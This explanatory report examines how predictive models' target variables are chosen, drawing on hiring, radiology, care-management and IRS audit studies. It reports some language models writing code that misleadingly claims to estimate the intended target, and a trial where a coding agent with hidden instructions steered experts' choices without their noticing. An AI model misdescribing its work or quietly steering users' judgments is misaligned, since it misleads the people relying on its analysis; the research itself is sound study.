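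In a pilot in autumn 2017, the HR managers asked 40 top-performing employees and more than 350 current candidates to play computer games and record answers to interview questions. Appraisal scores determined who counted as a top performer. Whoever wrote those appraisals, presumably the employees' own managers, therefore helped to set the target, perhaps years before anyone thought of building a model.

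The vendor decided what the model could take into account, because it supplied the games and offered to assess more than 150 skills and traits, such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks. An "AI team" of data scientists and a people-analytics manager then built the algorithm, which gave each candidate a percentage showing how closely their traits matched those of the top performers. The team also used the pilot results to calculate the score below which HR would reject candidates.

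The pilot also seemed to show why the company needed the tool. Assessors had tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR concluded that the assessors were biased. They may have been, but that conclusion depends on the appraisal scores being right. The appraisals were human judgements too, yet the company treated them as the truth. With only 40 top performers, chance could also explain some of the difference.

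Managers began to object once the system went live in 2018. A sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30% on the games. HR defended the result by saying it had to treat everyone consistently. Some senior managers worried that the company would keep hiring the same kind of person, and one spoke of "cloning people". When they assessed candidates in person, several started to focus on qualities that the games didn't measure.

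HR staff didn't apply the cut-off consistently. They required a match of at least 85% for a popular management programme in Germany but accepted less for a supply programme in the UK, which attracted fewer applicants. The cut-off therefore depended partly on how many people had applied, which has nothing to do with who would be good at the job. HR staff also sometimes let through people who had just missed the threshold.

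The argument peaked in spring 2019, when an analysis showed that human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager questioned whether the AI assessment worked at all, while the people-analytics manager had the same doubt about the human assessment. They couldn't settle the question by comparing the two assessments. They needed a separate measure, such as job performance after hiring, which the company would never have for the candidates it rejected.

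In the disputes that van den Broek and colleagues recount, people at the company challenged the match scores, the thresholds and each other's judgement, but nobody asked whether appraisal scores were a good way to identify the best employees. This evidence comes from a short paper with preliminary findings about one company.

*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a later and fuller study by the same researchers, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, follows developers building a hiring system at a large international organisation. It reports that the developers set out to keep hiring experts "out the loop" but ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (van den Broek, 2022) draws on three years of fieldwork with a hiring vendor and its main client. The fieldwork for these publications probably overlaps, so they shouldn't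 count as evidence from three separate companies.

Some vendors leave more of the choice to the buyer. Sartori and Collett (2025), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality*, interviewed 17 people at seven Italian companies that make AI recruitment tools and five that use them. One vendor tells its clients to pick the 12 soft skills that interest them most from a list. Another asks candidates to rate themselves on about 30 soft skills and compares the ratings with what the client wants. A system like this may not predict any recorded outcome. If it doesn't, the client's preferences serve as the target variable, and there are no labels to test the system against.

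Buyers and vendors may both struggle to explain what a tool does. One vendor's chief executive knew that its product used machine learning but couldn't say what kind, and added that outsiders had developed part of the technology. A client that had bought its system for speed admitted it had never considered how to keep the system from perpetuating social inequality. A regulator who asked an employer to disclose a target might have to ask the vendor, and then the vendor's supplier.

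Sartori and Collett were studying attitudes to inequality, so their interviews reveal only a little about targets. Only 12 of the 48 companies they approached in Italy took part, and none of the 20 US and UK vendors they contacted replied. Companies that agree to talk may well be more comfortable with their choices than those that don't.

### What a hospital learned by checking the labels

A buyer with enough expertise can investigate a tool much more thoroughly. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a major US hospital. They followed 23 managers, mostly practising radiologists, who were evaluating five imaging tools. The managers started with each tool's published accuracy, usually an AUC, then ran pilots comparing the tool's output with labels from the hospital's own experts.

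| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Taken further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Yes |
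| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 disease categories | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior radiologists | Yes |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |

All five tools disappointed in the pilots. One manager called the brain tumour outlines "atrocious", because they included parts of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers wanted to know why, and began to question the labels, including their own.

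They found that several tasks had no agreed right answer. Radiologists judge bone age by comparing a child's X-ray with an atlas of reference images, and different hospitals use different atlases. The same radiologist may also give different answers on different days. A score of 0.989 meant only that the tool usually came close to the opinions of three particular radiologists. One of the hospital's managers admitted to having no idea how good its own experts were.

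The developers of the breast cancer tools had relied largely on biopsies or a year's follow-up, which are better evidence than a radiologist's opinion. But the hospital's pilots mostly used one radiologist's judgement, with biopsy results or a three-month follow-up where available. The poor results could therefore reflect the hospital's labels as well as the tools. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a scan that looked clear had missed a cancer.

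The managers also found that the radiologists who read images for the mammogram study hadn't seen the patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted people and software to work from the same information. But in ordinary practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier scans would be committing malpractice. The tool's reported AUC advantage of 0.11 over radiologists may therefore be a poor measure of how it compares with radiologists doing their normal job.

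Most of these faults concern the quality of the labels, but the hospital also changed what one tool was meant to find. The chest tool sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read urgent cases first. For their pilot, the managers relabelled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients moved up the queue. The developers had defined an abnormality as something visible on the X-ray, while the managers wanted to know who needed attention soon. A buyer can make such a correction only if it knows what the labels mean and has some control over them.

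The managers went ahead with three tools despite the pilots. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve it, and they could tolerate some false alarms from the chest tool as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. They based their decisions more on how they planned to use the tools than on a finding that the labels were sound.

How much the managers could learn depended on what developers had published. They found out who had labelled the ultrasound tool's data from a table in a regulatory filing, but were frustrated by how little they could learn about the labels behind the bone age tool. Many of the managers practised the skill that the software was meant to imitate, and some led AI research, which are advantages few buyers share. An employer buying a hiring tool can't usually call on two specialists to relabel the cases. Lebovitz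 and colleagues studied a single hospital and describe much of what happened through managers' reactions, so their work can't show how far short most imaging tools fall.

### Where lawyers and compliance staff come in

None of the four accounts describes a lawyer or compliance officer helping to choose a target, but the law affected the choices in other ways. CarCorp had score ranges instead of exact scores because of a rule that protects people's credit records, and this contributed to the cruder target. The head of an essay-scoring project told Guerdan and colleagues that the team would need to be able to trust the labels if it ever had to justify a measurement decision legally, for instance in university admissions. To build that trust, the team had asked former teachers to explain why an essay had received its label.

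Lawyers may have been involved without the researchers seeing it. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed only data scientists, and the other researchers mostly followed the people who built, bought or used the tools. A lawyer who negotiated a vendor's contract might never have attended the meetings they observed. CarCorp dropped its project before it would have reached a pre-launch review. The fieldwork dates from 2017 to 2023, and firms may have brought in more legal review since. None of the studies covers how a lender decides what counts as a bad loan, a decision that may well get closer legal attention.

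Even a careful review before launch could miss how the target was chosen. Had CarCorp's model worked, a compliance officer would have received a system that predicted whether a borrower's credit score was above 500, along with its accuracy figure. The officer might have checked that figure for different groups of borrowers. But the officer would have had to ask the people who were in the meetings to learn that the company had first wanted to predict dealers' approvals, and had given up because dealers wouldn't share their data.

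## Experiments on how people and language models pick a target

CarCorp chose its target once, so nobody can tell what its data scientists would have picked with different tools. An experimenter can give many people the same choice and vary the tools. The same method works on language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models now write much of the code for predictive models.

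### Choosing among 55 targets

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 students to play a data scientist in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one scenario, the office wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring. All the participants had studied some machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems.

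Participants built targets from a list of ten yes/no survey answers, which in the mental health scenario ranged from "Frequently feel worried about mental health" to "Frequently washing hands". A target could be one answer or two joined by "or", which gave 55 candidates (10 single answers and 45 pairs). The system quickly trained a model on any candidate and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of people labelled 1 whom it correctly identified.

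The researchers measured how well each candidate matched the goal by using a language model to score how close the candidate's wording was in meaning to a description of the goal. They called this score relevance. Students' judgements agreed with the scores about as well as they agreed with other students' judgements.

Each participant did both scenarios, using a different version of the system for each, so 24 people used each version.

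| Version | Order of the 55 candidates | Scores on display |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No list; participants built their own | Model performance |
| Relevance first | Most relevant at the top | Relevance, with performance after a click |
| Performance first | Highest sensitivity at the top | Model performance |
| Pareto front | At the top, candidates that no rival beat on one score without losing on the other | Both |

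People who used the performance-first version, which showed only performance scores, chose less relevant targets than people who used the relevance-first or Pareto versions, but their models had higher sensitivity. Guo and colleagues report these gaps as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 is large. The gaps in relevance were 1.33 against the relevance-first version and 1.34 against the Pareto version, and the gaps in sensitivity were 0.84 and 1.13, respectively.

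Part of the relevance gap may come from the scoring, because two of the versions showed the same relevance score that was later used to judge the choices. When the researchers rebuilt the measure from participants' own comparisons of targets, the two gaps shrank to about 0.8.

People with the baseline version got no recommendations, yet their choices did not differ significantly from those of the performance-first group, so the ranking itself doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Baseline users typically began with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict, apparently because they saw a performance score after every attempt and nothing comparable for relevance. Data scientists in the interviews had likewise been firmer about accuracy than about validity.

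Participants didn't seem to notice the effect on their own choices. Whichever version they used, they rated their final target as moderately relevant, and on average they said they gave relevance and performance similar weight. One person using the performance-first version changed targets after seeing higher scores, and then decided that "there's a reason that this could be relevant". If a regulator had asked this person to justify the target, they would have sincerely given a reason they came up with after seeing the scores.

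Choosing a target because it is easier to predict can be reasonable. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would ideally like a warning 12 hours ahead, but a model that gives a reliable warning three or six hours ahead may help more patients. The experiment had no right answer because the researchers let participants decide how to balance the two aims. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and participants reported similar priorities, so the differences between their choices probably came from what they saw on the screen.

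The experiment also can't show how often relevance and performance conflict in practice, because the researchers picked survey answers for which the two conflicted and reused the mental health data under different names for the academic scenario. A relevance score based on wording would also miss some bad proxies. "Medical costs" and "health needs" are fairly close in meaning, and a reader can't tell from either phrase that one group of patients gets less care for the same illness.

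### Outcomes that earlier decisions have changed

Past help can change the recorded outcome, and this intervention effect can reverse a model's ranking. Suppose a hospital wants to enrol patients in a programme that prevents emergency admissions. Last year it enrolled 80 of its 100 heart failure patients and none of its 100 diabetes patients.

| | Heart failure | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of admission without the programme | 40% | 20% |
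| Risk of admission with the programme | 10% | Unknown |
| Patients enrolled | 80 | 0 |
| Admissions on record | 8 + 8 = 16 | 20 |

Among the heart failure patients, 8 of the 80 enrolled and 8 of the other 20 had an emergency admission. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 16% for heart failure patients and 20% for diabetes patients, so it ranks the diabetes patients higher. If the hospital follows the model and gives the heart failure patients' places to diabetes patients, it can expect heart failure admissions to rise from 16 to 40. Testing the model on held-out patients would not expose the problem, because the hospital allocated care to those patients in the same way.

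Write T = 1 for patients in the programme, T = 0 for everyone else, and Y(0) for the outcome a patient would have without the programme. The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), but the hospital needs P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x). One remedy is to train only on patients who weren't in the programme:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0)

For heart failure, that gives 8 / 20 = 40%, the correct figure. The remedy works only if the 20 unenrolled patients resemble the other 80. If nurses had enrolled the frailest patients for reasons nobody recorded, confounding would still make the estimate too low. If the hospital had enrolled all 100, it would have no outcomes for unenrolled patients to learn from.

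Child protection agencies face the same problem when they decide whether to "screen in" a hotline call about a child for investigation, which can lead to help for the family. The recorded outcome is often whether someone calls about the same child again. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (LLMs are large language models), Zhang and Coston give estimates from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The average risk of another call was about 30% if staff screened the first one out and 20% if they screened it in. Staff screened in about half the calls, so the recorded rate was 25%, but a screener needs to know the risk under each decision.

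### Whether language models correct for past decisions

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with this problem when someone asks them to build a predictive model. They tested six models in August 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. In September they added five newer ones: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol.

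The tasks were to help screen calls about children, pick patients for extra care, and pick jobseekers for training. Each request described the data, included ten sample rows, and asked for Python code. The researchers wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of guidance, and collected 9,240 responses.

An answer counted as right if its code used a suitable method to estimate the outcome without the intervention. The code could train a model only on people who hadn't received the intervention. It could also train on everyone, with the past decision as a feature, and then set that feature to "no intervention" when making predictions. The third method was to weight the cases of people who hadn't received the intervention so that they represented everybody. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and a researcher checked a sample. For the newer models, the two agreed on whether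 the code was right in 104 of 105 responses in the main sample.

The percentages below are the shares of responses with the right kind of code.

| Task | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, situation described | Newer models, situation described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

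Without guidance, the newer models answered correctly in 154 of 450 responses across the three tasks. They did best on the job-training task, at 78%, which used data well known in research on cause and effect. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had been trained on that research. If so, the 78% would be a poor guide to how they would handle an employer's own files.

The plain-language description that helped so much contained a strong hint. In the child welfare task, it included the points that screening might have protective effects and that the code could use the screening decision during training. An analyst who had never thought about the problem might leave out both. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses were right.

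The models often described the problem without fixing it. Without guidance, the newer models explained how past decisions affected the data but wrote code that ignored the effect in 57% of child welfare responses, 40% of health care responses and 14% of job training responses. Of these, 63 of the 86 child welfare responses warned that the code didn't estimate the outcome without intervention, but only 25 of the 60 health care responses did. Since the request asked for a model of the recorded outcome, predicting that outcome with a clear warning was arguably reasonable, but it would still cause harm if the analyst ran the code and skipped the explanation.

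When the request described the situation, 8.1% of the older models' responses misleadingly claimed to estimate the intended target, although the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15%.

Each request named the outcome to use, so the models did not have to choose one. In the health care task, that outcome was cost, so even a perfect answer would have estimated a patient's cost without the programme. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that cost is a poor proxy for health need and that they didn't test whether the models would object to using it.

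### Who made the choice when an agent wrote the code

An AI agent can carry out a whole analysis, including the choices along the way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still decides what to measure. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of decisions (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

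The participants used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advice programme or end it. They had to make several choices with more than one defensible answer, such as whether to measure the outcome by crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

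Participants followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the outcome measure, the figure was 92%. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. The agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The participants were estimating a programme's effect rather than building a predictive model, but a data scientist who asks an agent which outcome to predict is in much the same position.

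This makes a written justification less useful to a regulator. A firm could disclose its target, give good reasons for it and have a qualified employee sign the document, even though the agent had supplied both the target and the reasons. Asking the employee whether they or the agent chose the target might not help, because the employee may sincerely remember choosing it. Records of the instructions given to the agent and its replies would be better evidence, if the firm kept them. They could even make the choice easier to trace than CarCorp's, which emerged from months of meetings.

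A disclosure would also need to cover the training records. In the hospital example, the code that gets heart failure wrong and the code that gets it right differ only in which patients they train on. Zhang and Coston recommend checking which columns the code uses for the outcome, features and past decision, as well as which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it makes predictions. They haven't tested whether analysts who follow this advice catch more mistakes.

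Firms could also change how they use agents. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers suggest having the agent present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Turner recommends standing instructions for the agent to point out its choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently. An agent can also quickly train models on several targets, which makes the targets easier to compare.

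The trial's researchers also worry that many teams will use the same AI model and mistake its preferences for independent agreement. Firms left to choose their own targets might then all make the same error.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The students in the target-selection experiment worked alone for up to 15 minutes per task, and nobody would use their models. In an organisation, a doctor or student counsellor might have rejected hand-washing as a target at once, but a manager with a deadline could have pushed the team further towards whatever was easiest to predict. Guo and colleagues accept that experts may be less swayed by performance scores, though the farming trial suggests that professional experience doesn't protect people from an agent's arguments.

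In the language-model study, Zhang and Coston sent each request as a single message, with no analyst to respond to the output, and judged the code without running it. In a real project, an analyst might read the warning and ask for a correction, or might never look at the code. The percentages therefore don't measure how many faulty models would reach patients or families.

The experimenters also supplied the data, so nobody in the student experiment could ask the university to survey students again with better questions. CarCorp's data scientists, by contrast, asked the business team to start collecting dealers' decisions. Whether a firm will pay for better data, and wait for it, depends on budgets and on who bears the consequences of a bad target.

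## Audits that measured what a deployed model's target did

To find out how a target affects people, researchers need records from a system in use and a separate measure of what the system was supposed to find. Organisations rarely share both. A US hospital did so for software that ranked its patients, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, did so for its audits.

### Sicker patients with the same risk score

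Many US hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and doctor's appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the US each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The product needed no FDA review because US law exempts tools for managing patient populations.

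The hospital gave the team the scores of primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The team also had the insurance claims that the software used as features, which did not include race, and knew that the target was a patient's total medical costs over the next year. The team measured health separately, using the diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital's records. The team had no contact with the developer until the analysis was finished.

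The audit compared patients who had equal scores. Write R for the score and H for health. If a score means the same thing for both groups, then

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

so Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill on average. The team tested this, then ran the same comparison with costs in place of health.

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
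| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Costs in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, according to both diagnoses and blood tests. They had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher blood pressure.

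The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year, which is the kind of gap that *a* stood for in the earlier hospital example. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include difficulties with transport, work and childcare, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat them. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

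Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so barriers to care can affect measures based on health records too, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge in their playbook. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is wider than 4.8 against 3.8. The programme might also have changed the health of the patients it enrolled, but the team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

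### How many places depended on the target

The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. To estimate how much the disparity affected this group, the team simulated replacing a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

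A real model might not reach 46.5%, because the swaps used information the software didn't have, namely patients' race and illnesses recorded after it had produced its scores. The team therefore also trained three models with the same method and features, changing only the target. Each model selected its top 3% of patients.

| Target | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
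|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The group selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness among its patients. The models differed only in their target, so this comparison is much stronger evidence about the target than a disparity alone would be.

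Doctors' review evidently did little to correct for the software's bad target. The hospital sent doctors information about patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider each one for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

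After the team got in touch, the developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the features and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

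(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%.

Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the developer measured bias by counting chronic conditions and the new target gave weight to health. The 84% also comes from a trial on existing records. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the developer would put an improved target into a future version, but did not report that hospitals were already using one. Even so, the trial undermines any claim that changing the target would have required rebuilding the product.

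The developer chose cost as the target, as did much of the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used products by how accurately they predicted cost, so a hospital that relied on the comparison would have judged them by the wrong target. Cost was an understandable choice, since hospitals ran these programmes partly to save money. Avoidable costs would have been a better target even for a hospital that cared mostly about its budget, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on primary care and help at home.

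### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

The product was Impact Pro, sold by a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019, as the study appeared, New York's health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive with Linda Lacewell, head of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to investigate and show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory, or stop using it. They also told it to stop using any other analytics program that it could not show to be free of racial bias.

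New York officials called the UnitedHealth algorithm's results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They said state law prohibits insurers from using, producing or promoting a discriminatory algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* described the letter as the first step in an investigation.

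UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", as intended. It added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors could address. The researchers had found that the model predicted cost well, but the company's statement about accuracy did not explain why a hospital should use cost to decide who needs help.

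The officials objected to the software's "reliance on past health costs", which describes a feature, but the study had traced the bias to the target, future costs. UnitedHealth could have removed past costs from the features and still predicted future costs from diagnoses and prescriptions. Black patients would probably have remained at a disadvantage, because the model would still have scored patients by how expensive they were likely to be.

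New York asked the company to justify its results and threatened action against the product if it couldn't. The state did not ask the company to compare targets or tell it to adopt a different one. None of these news reports includes the outcome of the investigation.

In *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced that he and Senator Cory Booker had written to five large health companies, the FTC, and the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The New York Department of Financial Services later issued insurers general guidance on AI, which was not a ruling on Impact Pro. According to Newsday, the guidance requires an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a demographic group to look for a less biased alternative.

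### Predicting an error or predicting its size

The IRS has used predictive models to help choose audits since the 1970s, and these models have historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if the models predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead.

The researchers worked with the IRS and the Treasury, which gave them data from about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. In these audits, examiners check a return almost line by line. Because the taxpayers were chosen at random, the data avoid the selective labels problem of ordinary audits, which cover only people the IRS already had some reason to check.

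Write δ for the tax a person owes but didn't report, and X for what the IRS can see on the return. A model that predicts whether there is a significant error estimates

P(δ > $200 | X = x).

A model that predicts the extra amount owed estimates its average, E[δ | X = x]. Suppose a shop worker has a 90% chance of owing an extra $500, a business owner has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000, and each otherwise owes nothing more. A model that predicts the probability of owing more ranks the worker first (90% versus 30%), while the model that predicts the amount ranks the owner first ($6,000 versus $450).

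The team trained linear discriminant analysis and random forest models. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple statistical method like the one the IRS has historically used, and a random forest is a more flexible model that averages many decision trees. The team then simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers each model ranked highest, which matches the IRS's average audit rate in those years and amounts to more than a million returns a year.

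| Model | Target | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no significant error | Cost of audits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Probability of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Probability of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Dollars of unpaid tax | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

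With the probability target, the random forest was much better than the older method at finding returns with errors, but it found only half as much money. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. Changing the target to dollars shifted audits substantially towards people with high incomes and more than tripled the money found.

With the dollar target, almost one audit in four would fall on somebody who had made no significant error, compared with about one in 29 with the probability target. An agency whose priority was to avoid auditing honest taxpayers could defend the probability target, as long as it accepted who would be audited.

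Black and colleagues also tried to improve the distribution of audits without changing the target. They trained the random forest to treat income groups more equally, using two standard fairness rules based on error rates. The money found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion under one rule and $0.53 billion under the other, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the money found only slightly, to $3.00 billion, but a model trained on the dollar target found over three times as much.

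Even a good target doesn't determine who gets audited if the agency then ranks people by something else. The IRS can audit many low-income taxpayers cheaply by post, whereas wealthy people's returns often need specialist staff. In a simulation that chose audits to recover the most money per dollar spent, nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes, even though the model predicted dollar amounts.

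These figures come from simulations because the IRS keeps the details of its own models confidential. The random audits also miss some evasion by the rich. The older-style model selected more people at higher incomes, so the probability target alone can't explain why the IRS was auditing so many low-income people in 2014.

### Unpaid tax or overclaimed credits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, along with random audits. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their assumptions against a smaller set of people whose race they knew. Another choice about the target, namely which errors to look for, better explains the disparity.

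Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. According to government documents, the main programme for choosing audits of these claimants looks for people who claim credits they don't qualify for. Its target is therefore overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax.

The team simulated auditing 1.45% of EITC claimants under each target. They also simulated perfect prediction by ranking people by what the random audits had found, which amounts to running the oracle test on real data.

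| How the audits were chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices for tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect prediction | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, perfect prediction | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the direction of the racial gap. Even a model that identified overclaimed credits perfectly would select Black claimants almost twice as often as other claimants, at 2.31% against 1.23%. Prediction errors widen the gap to 2.84% against 1.09%, so the IRS would have benefited from a better model as well as a different target.

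Searching for unpaid tax selects different people from searching for overclaimed credits. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Of the returns a perfect search for overclaimed credits would pick, 80% wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 27% for a perfect search for unpaid tax. Black claimants appear to make this mistake more often. Elzayn and colleagues suggest one reason is a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

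In an earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) connected these results to the choice between probability and dollars as the model's target. They reported that designing a model to minimise audits that find nothing also tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

The IRS had reasons for concentrating on credits. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, improper payments rose from 24% of EITC payments in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and an average audit of a claimant takes staff five hours. Searching for all unpaid tax would find more money but require more expensive audits of business accounts. The choice of target therefore depended partly on government priorities and staffing, which a data scientist at the agency could hardly have changed alone.

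In 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also pointed to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Later that year, he said the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail of people claiming the EITC and certain other credits. The racial gap in the remaining audits still depends on what the model predicts.

### A comparison that organisations and regulators can repeat

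The care-management audit became the basis of the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, in which Obermeyer and colleagues explain how an organisation can audit its own models. They use "actual target" for the recorded outcome and "ideal target" for what the model ought to predict. The audit goes roughly as follows:

1. List every model in use, and make a senior executive responsible for the list.
2. Find out which recorded outcome each model predicts. Then ask the people who use the score what decision it helps them make, and write down the ideal target for that decision.
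3. Choose the groups to compare, and check that people with the same score have similar values of the actual target.
4. Find a recorded measure of the ideal target. Plot its average at each level of the score, with a separate line for each group. If one group's line is higher, its members have greater need than others with the same score.
5. Retrain the model on an outcome closer to the ideal target and draw the graph again. If no better outcome is on file, collect one, or stop using the model.

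The second step can expose problems before anyone does any statistics. For example, clinics want to know which patients will choose not to come, but they predict missed appointments, which also include patients who had no way of getting there. Similarly, a hospital may use a patient's physical mobility to decide whether to send them home, although whether they can live at home also depends on whether they can afford help.

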